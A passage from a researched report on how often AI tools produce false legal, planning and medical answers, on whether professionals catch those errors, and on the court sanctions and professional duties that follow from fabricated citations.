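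Even without measured error rates, users can check more carefully where errors are more likely. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 short cases on Indian contract law. The chatbots decided 80% to 100% of the cases correctly in two basic areas, including offer and acceptance. They got 50% to 70% right in a group of ten cases that mostly depended on a 2018 amendment. Ten cases are very few, but the result fits the errors found in Germany and China, where models used the wrong version of a law.

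The chatbots' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. Meta AI was wrong in 19 of the 60 cases while rating its confidence at nine or ten out of ten. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so in four cases. The chatbots were told to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound surer than usual.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

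*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that as AI makes legal work faster, the need to check its output by hand grows correspondingly, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). He reasons that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients and the more important checking becomes.

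The argument is plausible for legal research, but it doesn't show that the two amounts should cancel out. A citation takes about as long to look up whether the draft took a minute or a day to write. But the number of citations can increase, as it did with newer ChatGPT models, and the less famous cases those models cited are also harder to verify.

A Canadian commentary, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), replies that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, though it offers none of its own. A reader answered that invented cases are a special problem because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that one doesn't exist. Textbooks and ordinary case searches rarely cause this problem.

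Some answers take much less time to check than to produce. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to find the section that sets a deadline. If a model suggests a section, the lawyer needs five minutes to look it up and see whether it sets the deadline. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong and the lawyer then has to do the full search, the average is 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 minutes, less than half the time needed without the model.

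Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for law, in which a model may produce unreliable drafts as long as a strict automatic check rejects the bad ones. But the paper concedes that legal questions often have competing reasonable answers, which a program can't simply mark right or wrong.

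Omissions are the hardest errors to check. Williams points out that a reader can compare a false quotation with its source, but nothing in a draft shows that it leaves out a controlling decision. The only way to find out is to do the research again. In the deadline example, confirming what the section says takes five minutes, but confirming that no other provision extends the deadline could take the full hour. Williams suggests that when checking takes a long time, lawyers can split the work and use the tool only for the parts they can verify. They can also do without the tool, repeat the work in full, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk.

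#### Measured time savings

The best evidence on time comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which law students completed six realistic assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. The published version reports significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covers an earlier version, reports that 127 students took part and that they saved 12% to 37% of their time on those five assignments with AI. These time savings are too small to explain the largest productivity gains, so the productivity measure must also reflect better quality.

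These results suggest that checking doesn't always cancel out the gain. However, the students decided how much to check, and they didn't catch everything. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with three in work done with Vincent AI. If every student finished all six assignments, that is 11 in roughly 250 pieces of work. A lawyer who checked thoroughly enough to remove them would have saved less time. Both tools date from 2024, and newer ones may need less correction.

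Software can also make checking faster. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of legal complaints. When the software highlighted the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary, the average review took 83 seconds instead of 148. Highlighting the words shared by the complaint and the summary saved no time. In their own experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues found that AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference.

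### Whether professionals notice wrong advice

Checking an answer doesn't help if the checker accepts the error. Researchers call the tendency to defer to a machine's advice "automation bias", and they have studied it more in doctors than in lawyers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 involving 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the doctors received the original suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

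Three doctors who didn't know which group was which scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given the original suggestions and 73.3% in the group given the altered ones. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the reasoning score on the altered cases fell by about 23 points, twice the difference between the averages. The doctors being tested didn't have to use the suggestions, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

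The trial compared bad advice with good advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The cases were fictitious, and the errors were more frequent than a good model's would be.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw a retrieval system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system's advice led them to correct 110 of their 736 answers and change 23 from right to wrong.

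The sources made the doctors more willing to follow the system, whether it was right or wrong. The table covers only the cases in which the doctor and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| System right: doctor adopted its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| System wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

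This complicates the usual advice to check a model's sources. Checking was useful overall, because the system was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8% when most didn't. But doctors often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so some wrong answers may have been persuasive with or without a source.

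Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't reliably help clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another trial it cites, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

No published experiment appears to have given practising lawyers or planners wrong advice from a model and counted how often they noticed. The closest evidence in law is a survey in which John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they check AI citations against a proper legal source. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, but students who check more will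 also find more invented citations. The students rated themselves, and the ratings don't measure how many errors they would catch.

A trial with planners would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could change some of the thresholds in a model's answers about a zoning code, give planners the answers and the code, and record how many errors they corrected and how long the checking took. That would measure both *d* and *c* for a common planning task.

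## Professional duties and the record of errors

Professionals who pass on a model's false answer are generally responsible for it. The courts have the fullest public record of such errors, because opposing lawyers and judges look up citations and judges publish their decisions. Planners and doctors have similar duties, but the public record of their errors is much less complete.

### Mata v. Avianca

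In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline over an injured knee, and his lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented.

In June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to the legal data company Vaquill, he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by deliberately avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court. Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel on this requirement: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

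### A database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. He doesn't try to cover every false citation.

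*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database had 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. By late November the database had 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The entries mostly concern case law. An early snapshot of the database lists 50 decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026. In all 50, someone had invented, misquoted or misdescribed a court decision. Only three also involved a statute or other written rule, and two involved decisions that a later court had overturned. This fits the Japanese exam answers, in which models got precedents wrong far more often than statutes. But a judge will also notice a nonexistent case more easily than a real statute cited with last year's deadline, so citations to the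 wrong version of a law may be more common in filings than in the database.

#### Who filed them

Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Most of these, 885 (59%), concerned people who represented themselves, while 587 (39%) concerned lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

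The lawyers who submit filings with AI errors mostly come from small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases up to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small firms make more errors. They may simply have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake before it reaches the court.

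Most entries involving lawyers don't name the tool used. Vaquill found one named in only 117 of 587. About half of those 117 named ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

British figures are similar. Lee (2026), a barrister who compiled the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of its entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

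#### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people use AI, how often their filings contain an error, and how often a court notices the error and writes about it. As a made-up example, if people filed a million AI-assisted documents, 1% contained a false citation, and courts mentioned a fifth of those, there would be 2,000 recorded cases. At the same rate of mention, 100,000 documents with a 10% error rate would also produce 2,000 cases. Nobody knows the real number of AI-assisted filings, so the database can't show which example is closer to the truth.

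Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem because there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The number of cases can't establish that, since it leaves out every error that no court noticed.

Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Robert reports that the quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear, though, because he is still adding older decisions. The first three quarters now total 1,273 cases, more than the October count had for the whole of 2026. Judges may also be less inclined to comment on an error that no longer surprises them.

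The number of cases counted varies widely with the definition used. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau searched published judgments for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, so its total covers more than false law. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a "tear-jerking" statement for the sentencing judge.

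### Lawyers' duties in England

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ayinde was homeless, and his barrister argued that the council had to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. She cited a case called *El Gendi*, which doesn't exist. The citation number she gave belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates.

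She also got the statute wrong, presenting a power as a duty. She argued that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the word in the section is "may".

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them in court or in advice to a client. Those sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply.

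Judges can criticise a lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, refer the lawyer to a regulator or start proceedings for contempt of court. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. The lawyer must have known the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness isn't enough. The court added that public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient response to fake material.

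#### A signed statement about each authority

The ruling received wide publicity, but it didn't stop the errors. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration cases among others, saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. It therefore changed the form that starts a judicial review, a legal challenge to an official decision. A legal representative must now sign a statement that every authority cited exists, can be found using the citation given and supports the point it is cited for. *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains the change and warns that anyone who signs falsely should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator.

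The last part of the statement covers misattribution, and a lawyer can't honestly confirm it without reading the case.

In the same decision, the tribunal said that a supervising solicitor who fails to catch false citations in a junior colleague's work is likely to be more to blame than a solicitor who fails to catch their own. It also warned that pasting confidential documents into public chatbots such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality.

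One of the lawyers before the tribunal had cited a nonexistent case called *Horleston* and at first denied that he had used AI to draft the document. His best guess was that he had clicked on Google's AI mode during a search without realising it. When the judges asked Google's AI slightly different questions about *Horleston*, it named different panels, all made up of judges who could plausibly have sat on the Court of Appeal at the time.

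A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently because of a similar accident. The reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Duties and sanctions in the United States

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Its opinions are advisory, because each state regulates its own lawyers. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. This checking standard is more flexible than the English rule, but lawyers rarely have the error rates they need to judge a tool's reliability.

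Courts have left less room for judgement. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a case from Tennessee, a federal appeals court found more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) quotes the court's finding that some of the real cases cited didn't discuss the points they were supposed to support. The court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court held that a lawyer should personally read and verify every citation in a filing, however it was generated.

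The table shows recent sanctions, as reported by LawNext and Vaquill:

| Case | Court and date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 in total |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs |
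| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

Vaquill found a financial penalty or fee award in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The database records a professional sanction in 116.

How lawyers respond once an error is found can affect the penalty. The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both suggested that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had been more open. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, which the judge called a cover-up. Courts can also remove a lawyer from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute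 and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

Several states are also changing their rules. *Commit or Abstain?* describes three measures:

- California has required its courts since September 2025 to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations. Judges' own orders have sometimes cited invented cases.
- The State Bar of California proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and the rule was not yet in force in October.
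- The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

UNC Law Library adds that another state has changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, however, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

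### Planning appeals

In England and Wales, a developer who is refused planning permission can appeal, and the Planning Inspectorate handles most appeals. It allows people to use AI in the documents they submit if they take responsibility for the accuracy of the content. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* asks for a declaration when someone has intentionally used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, to summarise or analyse material, or to create or alter images. People don't need to declare spellcheckers, grammar suggestions or formatting tools.

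The declaration can be a few lines in a covering letter. It should state what the AI did and in which parts of the document, what checks the person made, and that they take responsibility. If several experts contribute to a case, each must make a separate declaration. In the Inspectorate's example, a planning agent used AI to find the relevant policies in the local plan, checked the results, and did not use AI for professional judgements about the proposal.

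Councils that use AI to summarise documents must also send the inspector the originals. Otherwise, the inspector might never learn about a resident's objection that the model left out.

The word "intentionally" limits the rule to people who know they are using AI. The lawyer who cited *Horleston* apparently didn't know that he was reading an AI answer, so a rule like this one would not have required him to declare it. A statement that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for would cover the error however it arose. The Inspectorate requires people to ensure that their material is accurate, but not to confirm each policy or case separately.

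Each side in a planning appeal normally pays its own costs, but an inspector can order a side that behaves unreasonably to pay the other's. The Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour. Planners and surveyors must also follow their professional codes. Since March 2026, a binding standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required members to assess the reliability of AI output that materially affects their work and to record the assessment in writing.

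There is little evidence on how often invented policies or cases reach planning appeals. None of the 100 entries in Lee's breakdown comes from the Planning Inspectorate, although some of the High Court cases could concern planning. Inspectors publish their decisions, but nobody appears to search them for hallucinations as Charlotin and Lee search court judgments, so the lack of recorded examples is weak evidence that hallucinations are rare in appeals.

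### Medicine

A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose is responsible for it even if a model suggested the dose. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. An injured patient can usually sue the doctor or hospital for negligence. The law is less settled on whether the company that made the model is also liable.

In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on how far a doctor is meant to rely on it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

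The condition assumes that doctors will notice a wrong recommendation if they can see the basis for it. The small trial with dermatology doctors gives some reason to doubt this, because they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

Rules vary on what patients must be told. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

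#### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how much prescription review doctors can give up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but renewals continue treatments that someone else chose.

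Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This reduces the problem of recall, because the system can't invent a drug, and it also limits the harm from a bad choice. Physician review loosens in stages:

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | A physician reviews each decision afterwards |
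| After 500 | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If 3% of the prescriptions were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in the first 100. Finding none is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

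An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner. The pilot's results will therefore provide little evidence about whether similar systems could safely prescribe riskier drugs.

### How the three professions compare

The table summarises the usual position in the places described above. Details vary between courts, states and countries:

| | Law | Planning | Medicine |
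|---|---|---|---|
| Who must verify | The lawyer who signs or relies on the work, and supervisors | Whoever submits the document | The treating doctor; in Utah's pilot, a reviewing physician |
| What they must disclose | Often nothing about AI, but some courts require a statement that authorities are genuine | Intentional, substantial use of AI, and the checks made | No general rule; California requires a disclaimer on some messages |
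| Who bears the consequences | The lawyer, through fines, costs and discipline, and sometimes the client | The party, through costs, and professionals through their codes | The doctor or hospital; the software company's liability is less settled |
| Whether errors become public | Often, if a court notices them | Inspectors' decisions are public, but no known tracker covers them | Seldom, because patient records are confidential |

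American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes many of these reports. A general chatbot that isn't a medical device falls outside that system. If a doctor prescribes a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot and a pharmacist corrects it, there will probably be no public record of the error. The small number of public medical cases therefore doesn't show that doctors rely on false answers less often than lawyers do.

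### Strict duties and people without lawyers

The main argument for strict duties is that the person who uses the model can check its answer most easily. A lawyer who drafts a brief knows which citations came from a chatbot, but the judge and the opposing lawyer don't, so they have to check them all. The Upper Tribunal calls the search for an invented case "a fool's errand" that takes judges' time away from other cases. Strict duties also protect clients, who usually can't tell whether their lawyer's citations are real.

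It is less clear that stricter rules reduce errors. Fictitious authorities became more common in the Upper Tribunal after the *Ayinde* ruling, and Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of American cases came after the bar association's opinion. She expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks and then file false citations anyway. Errors might have increased even faster without the rules, since more people were using AI, but nobody has compared similar courts with and without such rules.

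The objection is that duties designed for lawyers can be unmanageable for people who represent themselves. Many of them use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know how to find a judgment or tell whether it supports their argument. Pfefferkorn calls it "a scandal" that free and low-cost tools have misled so many of them.

Whether a rule covers people without lawyers depends on its wording. The Upper Tribunal's statement applies to legal representatives, and California's proposal applies to lawyers. The Texas proposal covers anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves.

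Courts already tend to be lenient with people who don't have lawyers. Of the 50 decisions in the January snapshot, 30 concerned such people. Fifteen of those 30 entries record a warning, and only two record a financial penalty or costs order. But one judge recommended dismissing a case permanently, and a court in Montana ordered a man to file paper copies of the source for every authority he cited. That order would be a nuisance for a law firm, but it could stop someone without access to a law library from making a legal argument.

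Leniency toward people without lawyers also burdens the other side, which has to answer the invented cases. The other side may be a large company, but it may also be a former spouse or a small landlord who has no lawyer either. A reasonable compromise would require everyone to cite only material they have opened and read, but reserve fines and professional discipline mainly for lawyers and for people who repeat the error after a warning. The reading requirement would be easier to justify where judgments are free to read. English courts can point people to the National Archives, but checking a citation for an American court may require a paid subscription.
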